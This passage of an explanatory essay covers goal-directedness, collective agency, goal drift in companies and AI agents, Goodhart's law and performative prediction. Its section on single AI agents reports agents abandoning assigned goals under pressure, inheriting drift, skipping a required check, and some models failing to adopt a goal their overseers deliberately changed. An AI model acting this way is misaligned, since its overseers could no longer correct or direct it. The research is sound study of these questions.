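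A recommendation system shows why this matters for safety. Some researchers had proposed that such a system should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually build the user model from past clicks. If people start to respond differently to recommendations, the user model changes and so do the recommendations. The system therefore adapts to its own effect on people's opinions, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

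Testing for adaptation gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their example also has a mouse and some cheese, but no ice. They take a possible goal, getting the cheese, and imagine mice that pursue it with every degree of skill, each behaving as randomly as its level of success allows. They then find the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one. The score is how much better its predictions are than a coin toss, measured with natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the behaviour is unrelated to the cheese.

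### From many agents to one

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) addresses when several agents amount to one, which none of the tests above was built to decide. Under its definition, a group is a collective agent when treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal successfully predicts what the group does.

The analysis starts with a causal game, which consists of a diagram and the rule behind each variable, such as how an agent chooses or how an action changes the world. The diagram shows what each agent decides, what those decisions affect and what payoff each agent is trying to increase. The usual assumption is that each agent gives its best response, which is the rule with the highest expected payoff given everyone else's rules. When every agent does this at once, the game is in a Nash equilibrium, and no agent can gain by changing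 its rule alone.

The analyst next draws a simpler game in which one agent stands for the whole group, and defines a translation between the two games. To check the simpler game, the analyst changes a rule in the detailed game, lets all the agents adjust, and translates the outcome. The analyst then translates the rule change, makes it in the simpler game, and lets the single agent adjust. The simpler game is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if both routes give the same outcomes with the same probabilities for every change the translation covers. The group's goal is then whatever the single agent pursues.

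The main example is the actor-critic method, a common way of training AI by trial and error. One component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither is trying to get the reward.

Suppose a machine has a good state, which gives a reward 90% of the time, and a bad state, which gives one 20% of the time. Pressing a red button leads to the good state 10% of the time, and pressing a blue button leads to it 60% of the time. An accurate critic predicts a reward 27% of the time for red and 62% for blue, so the actor presses blue. If someone swaps the buttons' wiring, the critic's predictions swap too and the actor presses red. A single reward-seeking agent would also press blue before the swap and red after it. Jørgensen and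 colleagues prove that this match holds for any such probabilities, which makes the single agent a valid abstraction of the actor and critic together.

The proof solves a puzzle that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised in 2019. In practice, an actor-critic system has an incentive to influence the state of the world, but a standard way of reading incentives from such diagrams seemed to imply that it had none. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that a one-agent diagram would also describe the system accurately, and the 2026 paper explains why.

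Companies often divide work in a similar way. Suppose analysts at the chatbot company forecast how well each version will do and earn bonuses for accuracy, while managers release the version with the best forecast. If the company checks the forecasts against user ratings, the analysts and managers together will behave as if they wanted high ratings, even if nobody on either team cares about ratings. This parallel assumes the forecasts are accurate, as the critic's predictions are in the proof.

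A shared goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for a collective agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff. They each get 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, but two separate agents can get stuck at 0 because neither gains by switching alone. Treating the pair as one agent therefore sometimes predicts the wrong outcome, so the pair is not a collective agent when each agent makes its best response to the other's choice. It is a collective agent if each assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. *Discovering Agents* considers a human and a robot with the same payoff. Its method assigns all their decisions to one agent, which the paper treats as an error to be fixed.

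### When no collective agent can appear

Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. An agent indifferent between all outcomes has no reason to prefer one action to another, so whatever it does counts as rational. Jørgensen and colleagues call an agent non-trivial only if its way of choosing changes when the rules around it change.

They then prove a theorem for cases where the simpler game is a valid abstraction and every change that could be made in it corresponds to some change in the detailed game. In these cases, a group cannot be a non-trivial collective agent if two conditions hold. The components that make up the group must have fixed rules, which stay the same even if the rules elsewhere change, and the simpler game must keep all the information those components act on. The group then responds to the same inputs in the same way every time, so it never adapts.

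The second condition is needed because a summary can make fixed behaviour look adaptive. Suppose a group of customer service bots gives short answers to easy questions and long answers to hard ones. If an analyst records only that a customer asked a question, not how hard it was, the group will seem to change its behaviour when harder questions arrive and the answers get longer, even though every bot is still following the same rule.

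The chatbot company doesn't meet the first condition, because its engineers keep retraining the model and its managers change their choices when users do. The theorem therefore can't rule out that the company is a collective agent, though this doesn't prove that it is one. The theorem is also less reassuring about modern language models than it may seem, because a model with fixed weights can still read a message about a change in its situation and act on it. Under the theorem, this counts as an old rule applied to a new input, but someone worried about what the model will do next may not care about the distinction.

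### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Exact abstractions are rare, so Jørgensen and colleagues also test how well an approximate one predicts. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, the smallest with 99 and the largest with 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's payoff is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for the world. Citizens gain from their own country's pollution up to a point, lose from everyone's, and differ in how much they care about each. The experimenters then reduce how much some citizens gain from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and see how the votes change.

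The simpler game has five agents instead of 1,000. Each country has a single payoff of the same form, and a neural network learns how changes in citizens' preferences alter the countries' preferences. The experimenters trained the network on 1,000 sets of changes and tested it on 500 others. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted that pollution levels would stay the same.

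| Voting rule | Error when treating countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

In VCG voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total payoff for its citizens. In median voting, the country takes the middle vote. With a random dictator, each country picks one citizen by lot and follows only that citizen's preferences.

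The VCG result was bound to be good, because the sum of the citizens' payoffs has the form that the simpler game assumes. The 95% therefore measures how well the network learned something already known to be true. The median result is more informative, since nothing guaranteed that a country would behave like one agent under that rule. Under the random dictator, the country's apparent preferences change with each draw, so no single goal fits them. Part of the error under this rule is also due to chance, which no model could predict.

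The baseline is also easy to beat, because it ignores the changes and almost any model that took account of them would do better. A harder test would compare the five-agent game with a statistical model that predicts pollution directly from citizens' preferences, without using countries' goals. If the two did equally well, assigning goals to countries would be convenient but wouldn't explain why the game predicts well.

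Still, the citizens in the simulation were the same under all three voting rules, and whether their country acted like one agent depended on how it combined their votes. By the same reasoning, two companies with similar staff, users and models could differ in whether they have a system-level goal, meaning a goal that best predicts what the whole system does even if nobody in it holds that goal.

### When several goals fit

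Ruling out trivial goals still leaves the problem that several serious ones may fit the same behaviour. This happens even in the simulation. A country's pollution in equilibrium depends on two numbers, its appetite for polluting and its concern about the world total:

q = appetite/2 − concern × Q

Suppose the world total is 10 and a country pollutes 2. It might have an appetite of 6 and a concern of 0.1, or an appetite of 8 and a concern of 0.2. Both give 2, so that result alone can't show which is right. But if other countries' cuts bring the world total down to 5, the country will pollute 2.5 in the first case and 3 in the second. The experimenters estimated concern this way, by changing preferences in other countries and watching how each country responded.

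Goals that usually go together are hard to tell apart by observation alone. MacDermott and colleagues tested simulated agents on a grid with a cliff and made the goal easier by enlarging the area that counted as success. As the area grew, the agents' scores for pursuing their actual goal fell, because success was weaker evidence that they were trying to achieve it. Their scores stayed high when the experimenters searched for any goal that fitted the agents' behaviour, because the agents always headed for the nearest part of the goal area and so seemed to be aiming only for that part.

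MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can affect one thing only through another, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate thing as towards the final one. Suppose the chatbot company's releases affect its revenue only by bringing users back. They will then look at least as well aimed at return visits as at revenue, even if every manager thinks only about money. To tell the two goals apart, someone would have to break the link between them, for example by charging users in a way that made frequent visits unprofitable.

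The result also depends on what the observer chooses to measure. A language model can get the highest possible score for being directed towards the exact text it produces, but this doesn't explain why it produced that text. A system can also score low because the observer didn't measure what it was pursuing, so a low score is weak evidence that a system has no goal.

For the chatbot company, "give good advice", "get high ratings" and "bring users back" might all predict the first year of releases about equally well. The company could still have a goal, and one description could still be better than the others, because they predict different behaviour when good advice gets low ratings or when happy users have no reason to return. Until something like that happens, an observer would have to report several possible goals.

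### What a test on a real company would need

Nobody appears to have applied the 2026 method to a working company. Jørgensen and colleagues present even its use on groups of language models as a proposal. They suggest using it to check whether AI models that are meant to debate each other before a judge are working together instead, and to identify what goals groups of models appear to pursue when they share a memory or an environment.

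An investigator would first have to choose variables they can both measure and change, such as the version released, the ratings and the number of users who return. They would also have to decide who belongs to the group, because the evidence could support treating the company as one agent that responds to its users without supporting treating the company and its users together as one agent.

The harder task is to change the rules that parts of the system follow and give everyone time to adjust. An ordinary A/B test only changes what some users see for a few weeks, while the managers go on choosing versions as before. A suitable change would be replacing ratings with a different measure for a year, or moving the product to a country whose users dislike praise. Jørgensen and colleagues trained and tested their network on 1,500 sets of changes. A company making one set a month would need 125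 years to make that many, so an investigator would have to use a much simpler model with far fewer unknowns.

A company may also never reach equilibrium, the state the method describes. Its users, models and competitors keep changing, and groups of learning agents can cycle without reaching it. An investigator could look at periods when little was changing, though those may not be the periods people most want to understand.

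Finally, the investigator would need to write down three rival sets of predictions before each change. The first would assume that the whole company has a single goal, the second would be based on the separate aims of its managers, engineers and users, and the third would be a statistical forecast that assumes no goals. If the single-goal predictions were the most accurate for changes not used to build any of the models, that would be good evidence that the company is a collective agent.

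A company could run a smaller version of this test in software. It could copy its training and release process, replace real users with simulated ones, and have a program choose the highest-rated version of the chatbot. Engineers could then make the simulated users dislike flattery and count how many rounds it took to produce a blunter chatbot. This would leave out the managers, who might step in before the flattery went too far, but it could show what the rest of the system tends to pursue when nobody intervenes.

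## What it means for a system's goal to drift

Goal drift is a change in the goal that best predicts a system's behaviour, when no part of the system decided on that change. For example, in the chatbot company's first year, counsellors might read a sample of the chatbot's conversations, and managers might twice hold back a top-rated version because the counsellors think its advice is poor. In the third year, the counsellors still write their reports, but the managers release the top-rated version whatever the reports contain. Nobody remembers deciding on this change, and new managers copied what the previous ones had done.

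The company faced the same conflict between ratings and good advice in both years but settled it differently. That difference is better evidence of drift than a change in the chatbot's replies, because a system with a fixed goal can behave very differently from one year to the next.

### Four changes that look like drift

One reason a system's behaviour may change without its goal drifting is that its surroundings change. Suppose a rival chatbot closes and its users, mostly students who want their essays corrected, move to the company's product. These students rate blunt replies more highly, and six months later the chatbot is blunter with everybody. The company is still pursuing high ratings, so its goal hasn't drifted. To check, engineers could rerun the monthly tests with only the original users. If sympathetic versions win again, the chatbot became blunter because of the new users rather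 than a change in the goal.

A system can also get better at raising the same proxy. Suppose the company buys more computing power and tests 40 versions a month instead of four, which increases the information in each month's choice from 2 bits to about 5.3. One of the 40 tells users that their critics are jealous of them, and it gets the highest ratings. High ratings and good advice always differed, but the difference rarely mattered with only four versions to choose from. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Engineers could test this explanation by going back to the old model and trying four versions a month. If the flattery stays mild, the company was probably pursuing ratings all along. The managers who ignore the counsellors' reports would keep ignoring them regardless of how many versions they tested.

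Managers sometimes change a goal on purpose. Suppose the board decides in March that the chatbot should sell subscriptions, and from April the managers choose versions by sales instead of ratings. Evidence of a deliberate change is a dated decision by someone entitled to make it, followed by a change in which versions win. But if versions that sold well had already started winning the previous autumn, the board may only have approved earlier drift. A series of small decisions can also amount to drift. For example, five managers in turn might each give the counsellors slightly less influence, until the counsellors have none even though nobody decided that they should have none.

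Finally, people may come to want something else. Users who once asked what to do about a quarrel might now mostly want someone to listen. A company that has always tried to give users what they want would then make its chatbot more sympathetic. Researchers could ask current users, and similar people who have never used the chatbot, whether they prefer its first-year or third-year replies, then compare the answers with the preferences both groups gave in the first year. If both groups have come to prefer more sympathetic replies, the cause is probably outside the company. If only the users have, the chatbot may have changed what they want.

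This comparison needs a good record of what people wanted at the start, which may not exist. In *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) note that people often don't know all their own goals, and discover or revise them as they work. They add that using generative AI may affect which goals people form.

### Parties, bureaucracies and a polio charity

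Sociologists were describing changes in organisations' goals long before people worried about AI. Robert Michels's *Political Parties*, written before the First World War, described how the leaders of socialist parties and trade unions escaped their members' control. Early leagues of Italian farm workers had supervised their leaders closely. A leader needed four-fifths of the vote to be elected, and written authority signed by every member to begin wage negotiations. As such organisations grew, their work became more specialised, they came to rely on full-time paid officials, and members received only summary reports. In theory the leaders still carried out the members' orders, and Michels notes that they gained their freedom without any special change in the rules.

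Michels's evidence that leaders controlled their parties is stronger than his evidence of how they used that control. Leaders whom nobody supervises may still want what their members want. To show that a party's goal had moved, he would need cases where the interests of leaders and members conflicted and the leaders' interests won. He does report that even the most radical socialists thought it better to give up democracy than organisation if the two clashed, because organisation was the only way to achieve socialism. This could mean that officials had come to value the party machine for its own sake, or that socialism had always been the goal and democracy only a means to it. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that professional officials tend to dominate large parties, which is a weaker claim than Michels's "iron law of oligarchy".

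Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, described a process he called the displacement of goals. A bureaucracy needs officials who follow its rules reliably, so it encourages them to feel more strongly about the rules than the work requires, as a margin of safety. Pensions and promotion by seniority also reward caution. Officials come to value the rules for their own sake, and apply them even in unforeseen cases where doing so defeats the rules' purpose.

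Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, though he had gone with an American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag, to a region the United States had some claim to.

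The case fits Merton's account, but it could also be a fixed proxy failing in unusual conditions. If five years' residence is a proxy for attachment to the country, it works well for most people but fails for someone on a polar expedition. The officials also had a reason not to treat the expedition's base as American soil, since doing so would interfere in international questions outside their authority. A better test of displacement would be whether they accepted a rule that served the same purpose without this problem. Merton thought officials often resist such changes, partly out of pride in their established way of working.

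A third kind of change, which sociologists call goal succession, happens when an organisation achieves its goal and adopts another. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and it recruited thousands of volunteers. The sociologist David Sills studied them in *The Volunteers* (1957), when a vaccine was already bringing the disease under control. Engage's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* explains that the foundation had to consider what would happen to its volunteers' energy and devotion once they had done their job. Since 1958 the charity, now called the March of Dimes, has funded work on birth defects, premature birth and low birthweight.

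The foundation changed its policy deliberately, so this doesn't count as drift. It seems unlikely that its real goal had always been to keep itself going, and that it changed causes only because the vaccine changed its circumstances. The foundation helped to fund Jonas Salk's research, and if it had cared mainly about its own survival, it would have had little reason to pay for a vaccine that could make it unnecessary. Self-preservation is a more plausible motive for the years after the vaccine succeeded, when finding a new cause served both the foundation and the public.

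### Choosing a baseline

A claim about drift needs a starting date. Someone who gave money in 1940 to end polio might have felt by 1960 that the foundation had abandoned its purpose, while someone who first gave in 1959, to support research on birth defects, would have seen no change. Similarly, an auditor who arrives at the chatbot company in its third year and treats that year's practice as normal will miss all earlier changes.

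Anyone who claims that the company has drifted from what someone intended also needs to identify that person or group. The company's engineers, investors and users wanted different things from the start, so the same change can bring it closer to what investors wanted and further from what users wanted. Drift can also be good. A company that set out to make people dependent on its chatbot might drift towards giving good advice, perhaps because the employees who cared about advice stayed longest.

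Drift can be hard to distinguish from a legitimate revision of a goal. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tests AI agents that spend hours building browser games, and checks separately whether their work still serves the task and whether it follows their original plan. On the largest tasks, the share of steps by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol that followed the plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run, but every step the researchers sampled still served the task. Most of the unplanned work was on additions approved after the agent made its plan. The researchers call this adaptation, and recommend judging a long run by its current goal instead of its first plan.

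This works if someone clearly has the authority to approve changes. In a company, the people who approve changes may themselves be drifting, and judging them by their current goal would hide the drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes the same difficulty for military agents. There is still no standard test for distinguishing an agent that has adapted its priorities to new intelligence from one that has drifted by pursuing a mistaken interpretation of its orders.

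One possible test is whether the people who held the earlier goal would accept the new one if they knew what had happened since. Many of the polio foundation's early supporters would probably have accepted its new cause once they learned that the vaccine worked. The chatbot company's first-year managers, who twice sided with the counsellors, would probably object to what their successors do.

A system's earlier members can be wrong about what its goal should be. If a club that once barred women now admits them, its founders' disapproval doesn't make the change illegitimate. It may be more useful to ask how the change came about. Open debate, followed by a vote that could have gone the other way, is some evidence that the change was legitimate. A change that nobody noticed lacks that evidence, even if people later decide they like it.

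### Drift in a single AI agent

Choosing a baseline is easier with a single AI agent, because researchers can write its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. A model might have the goal of minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, while coming under pressure from emails and news articles to pursue profit instead. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

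The researchers compared each run with a baseline run without such pressure. If a model put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies in the baseline run and 60% under pressure, its drift score was 0.2. They counted only movement away from the assigned goal, so a model that followed the goal more closely under pressure scored zero.

All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted to some extent. When their instructions simply told them to maximise profit and the messages favoured lower emissions, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced the drift considerably. In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards reducing emissions, then switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of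 pursuing profit. The models were generally worse at selling shares they should no longer hold than at avoiding wrong purchases.

Arike and colleagues also tested whether models drift because their instructions have less effect as the conversation grows longer. But when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they filled the conversation with examples of the model replying in nonsense, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that models tend to continue patterns in the conversation, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

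Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the trading test on several models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 quarters. But when those models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the tests.

Menon and colleagues also tested a deliberate change of goal by rewriting a model's instructions partway through to replace profit with low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. A record that someone decided to change a system's goal is therefore not enough to establish that the goal changed.

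Some apparent drift may come from goals that an agent already had. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to favour one value over another, and put comments in the code that argued for the opposite. In one experiment, they told GPT-5 mini to save time by skipping a repeated security check. By the ninth of 12 tasks, it was breaking this instruction in every run. It was much less likely to drift when its instructions favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Perhaps the model already preferred security because of its training, and the comments gave it a reason to act on that preference. If so, it drifted from its instructions, but its own goals may not have changed. Some violations in other experiments may also have been ordinary mistakes, since a second check found no sign that the agents had planned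 them.

Other failures are easy to confuse with drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, distinguishes an agent whose actions become less accurate from one whose objective changes. It also warns that software that shortens an agent's record to save space may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up recently. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that even leading models can lose their usual assistant manner after long coding sessions. This need not mean their goal has changed, since an agent that becomes curt can still be fixing the right bug.

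Current agents seem to stay on task well without deliberate pressure. In the game-building tests, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3 were serving the task in 96 to 100% of sampled steps. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3's lowest score came in the first quarter of the run, whereas gradual drift would have put it near the end.

A combined system can drift even if every model in it passes tests like these. The chatbot may follow its instructions in every conversation while the managers gradually change how they choose the next version. The company also has no single written goal to compare its behaviour with, and nobody can rerun its third year under different conditions. The finding about inherited drift may still be relevant, because a new manager who learns the job by studying past releases is in a similar position to a model that takes over from GPT-4o mini.

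### Separating growth from change

In a market with several companies, the average can move even if no company changes, because some grow faster than others. The Price equation separates this effect, which is selection, from changes within the companies. George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, developed it around 1970 to study evolution:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Suppose three chatbot services each choose between possible replies using a score that depends partly on how likely a reply is to keep the user engaged. In the equation, z is the weight a service gives to engagement, and Δz is how much the service changes that weight over a year. Its growth factor, w, is its number of users at the end of the year divided by its number at the start. A bar over a letter means an average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average weight across all users.

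Cov(w, z) is the covariance between a service's growth and the weight it gives engagement. It is positive if services that give engagement more weight tend to grow faster. E(w × Δz) is the average change in that weight within services, with each change multiplied by the service's growth, because a change affects more people in a service that gains users. The equation divides both terms by average growth, w̄, so that growth of the whole market doesn't count as a change in the weight. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the first term selection and the second transmission, and notes that the same split applies outside biology.

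Suppose each service starts with a million users.

| Service | Weight at start | Growth factor | Users at end | Weight at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 900,000 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1,000,000 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1,100,000 | 0.61 |

The average weight at the start is 0.4 and average growth is 1. To find the covariance, take each service's distance from average growth, multiply it by its distance from the average weight, and average the results:

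[(−0.1 × −0.2) + (0 × 0) + (0.1 × 0.2)]/3 = 0.0133

Each service raised its weight by 0.01, so the second term is:

[(0.9 × 0.01) + (1.0 × 0.01) + (1.1 × 0.01)]/3 = 0.01

The average weight therefore rises by 0.0233, from 0.4 to 0.4233. Selection accounts for 0.0133 of this and change within services for 0.01. If the services had grown as they did but none had changed its weight, more than half of the rise would still have happened.

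This could be goal drift in the market as a whole, even if each company deliberately chose its own increase, because nobody chose the change in the average. But the weight is only a setting, and someone would still have to show that it predicts what the market tends towards.

Researchers have used the equation to study groups of people as well as genes. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, for example, applies a version of it to online communities. Critics object that the equation is true by definition and so explains nothing. Gardner replies that the equation is meant to define selection, and that predicting what will happen requires a model with more assumptions.

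The equation can't show what caused either part of the change. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, stresses that the second term contains everything other than selection. In the example, the extra 0.01 could come from a decision by managers, an idea copied from a competitor or a software fault. The equation also doesn't contain enough information to predict later years, when the services' growth factors might be different.

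Even the selection term doesn't show that giving engagement more weight made a service grow. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, point out that a third factor could have caused both the extra weight and the growth. Service C's investors might have paid for a large advertising campaign and also pressed its managers to increase engagement. The covariance would still be 0.0133 even if the advertising had attracted all the new users.

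Okasha and Otsuka also show that the effects of the two processes don't always add up to the total change. They do in this example, because every service changed its weight by the same amount. Suppose instead that only C changed its weight, by 0.03. The average would rise by 0.0243. Without the differences in growth it would rise by 0.01, so those differences add 0.0143. Without C's change it would rise by 0.0133, so that change adds 0.0110. These effects sum to 0.0253, more than the total, because C was also growing, which increased the effect of its change on the average.

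The equation doesn't supply the causal assumptions needed to work out what would have happened without one of the processes. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, argues that Okasha and Otsuka's method relies on poorly justified assumptions of this kind and neglects hidden common causes. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, is more optimistic about adding causal assumptions, but agrees that the split by itself is "purely a description of change". An experimenter could test whether engagement attracts users by changing its weight in some randomly chosen services and comparing their growth with that of unchanged services.

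## How measures and user feedback change what a system pursues

A company that gives more weight to engagement does little harm as long as engagement tracks what its users want, as it often does at first. But once the company aims to increase a measure such as clicks, that measure can become a worse guide to what users want. The product can also change the users whose clicks it records.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

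The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these breakdowns into four types, according to what makes the measure diverge from the goal.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose that differences in the chatbot company's ratings are due half to the quality of the advice and half to luck. A version rated two points above average is then likely to be only one point above average in quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. The top-rated version is still better than average, though by less than its ratings suggest. A manager who knows how noisy the ratings are can allow for this.

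In extremal Goodhart, the measure works in ordinary conditions but fails in extreme ones, like a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. Among the company's early versions, the more sympathetic ones may have given better advice, perhaps because they used more of what the user told them, but that is not evidence that a version that agrees with everything would also give better advice.

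Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because they contain more information, but training a model to write longer answers can make it pad them. The models in that study were too weak to manipulate their reward on purpose, and the paper warned against applying its results to stronger ones. Shapira and his colleagues tested public reward models in 2026 and found that they were still imperfect.

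In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit a measure for their own aims. In a well-known story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A competitor could similarly exploit the chatbot company's user ratings by paying people to give a thumbs-up to the chatbot's worst versions.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial type is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional type doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters here because simple noise can't explain why a chatbot would get worse as its ratings rise. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does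 harm. They prove that the result depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such gaps are rare but not vanishingly rare, the strong form becomes more likely.

Nobody can tell in advance where a proxy will start to do harm, so Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit how far they optimise. Their argument depends on the harm being irreversible, because they expect highly capable systems to resist correction. But a company can withdraw a chatbot that flatters people, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o. For such a product, regularly checking user ratings against a separate measure of good advice may be enough.

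The company's goal does not have to change in any of the four types, so each can be a case of a poor proxy rather than goal drift.

### Failures that need several parties

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) extends the list to cases where an agent harms its own interests because of what other agents do.

| Failure | How it happens | Example |
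|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents' actions, each harmless alone, together push a system past a limit | Groups in different regions catch the fish they can see, and the whole population collapses |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals waste effort competing | Scientists spend so long seeking grants that less research gets done |
| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits the gaps in another's picture of the world | Traders make deals designed to trick others into buying or selling |
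| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence | People post false reviews |
| Goal co-option | One agent alters the software or data that another relies on | An attacker changes some of the labels in a training set |

The first two cases can happen without anyone intending harm. Manheim mentions two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an unremarkable biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Suppose one owner sets a program to always charge 1% less than its competitor, and the other owner sets a program to always charge 25% more. If both programs work exactly as instructed, each round multiplies the price by about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $10 million in 58 rounds.

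This is a runaway result, but it isn't goal drift either, because the two programs push the price up from the first day. An attacker who edits training labels may well change what a model pursues, but the attacker chose that change. Manheim's models are simple illustrations. Manheim accepted that the failures seen by 2019 had done little damage, but expected them to get worse as companies deployed more systems.

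### Predictions that change what they predict

Manheim also mentions, but sets aside, systems that learn from their own effects. For example, a model may predict more crime in one neighbourhood, so police send more officers there. The officers find more crime, and their records become the model's next training data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues analyse such cases mathematically. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default, for instance, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

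Their framework describes a model by its settings, θ, and writes D(θ) for the data that appear once a company has deployed it. Retraining chooses the settings that would have made the smallest errors on the data from the previous model:

next θ = the θ with the lowest average error on D(current θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back.

Suppose the users of a video app click on outrage videos at a rate of 0.3 plus 0.6 times the share of outrage in their feed, because seeing outrage makes them readier to click on more of it. Each month the app estimates the click rate from the previous month's data, and makes the share of outrage in the next feed equal to its estimate:

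next share = 0.3 + 0.6 × current share

If an app starts with no outrage, the share of outrage in its feed rises to 0.3, then 0.48, then 0.588, and settles at 0.75, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. If it starts with nothing but outrage, the share falls to 0.9, then 0.84, and settles at the same point. The share approaches 75% from any start and returns there if someone disturbs it. This makes the feed an optimising system in Flint's terms, though nobody chose 75% as a target.

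Once the feed has settled, the model correctly predicts that users will click on 75% of the outrage videos they see. But the rate would be close to 30% in a feed with hardly any outrage, so a company that took 75% as a measure of its users' tastes would be including the effect of its own feed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name, and this example shows one difference between them. The prediction remains accurate throughout, so checking its accuracy would not reveal a problem.

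Whether retraining settles depends on the coefficient, which is 0.6 here. If it were 1, the share would rise by 0.3 every month, and no share would satisfy the equation. With a higher coefficient, such as the pricing programs' 1.24, the share would rise even faster. A real feed can't contain more than 100% outrage, so with a coefficient of 1 it would reach 100% in the fourth month and stay there. Any coefficient above 0.7 would eventually fill the feed with outrage, because the equation would settle above 100% or not settle at all.

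Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. Retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε is how far the data shift when the model's settings change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the error function and β is how quickly its slope can change. For squared error, which the video app could use, γ and β are equal, so the condition is simply that 0.6 is less than 1.

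They also give examples where retraining never settles. One resembles a traffic app whose users avoid roads it predicts will be busy and crowd onto roads it predicts will be clear, so each retraining reverses the last prediction. No single model is stable here, but the app could reach stability by choosing at random among several models in fixed proportions. Such a mixture isn't necessarily good for users. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) builds on a proof that a stable mixture can always be found efficiently, and describes a way to find one with far fewer trial releases.

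### A case for optimism about retraining

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the same kind of equation and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The 0.3 in the example is what Hardt calls a stable signal, the part of people's response that doesn't depend on the model. Engineers can add a penalty for large predictions, which changes the equation to:

next share = (0.3 + 0.6 × current share)/(1 + penalty)

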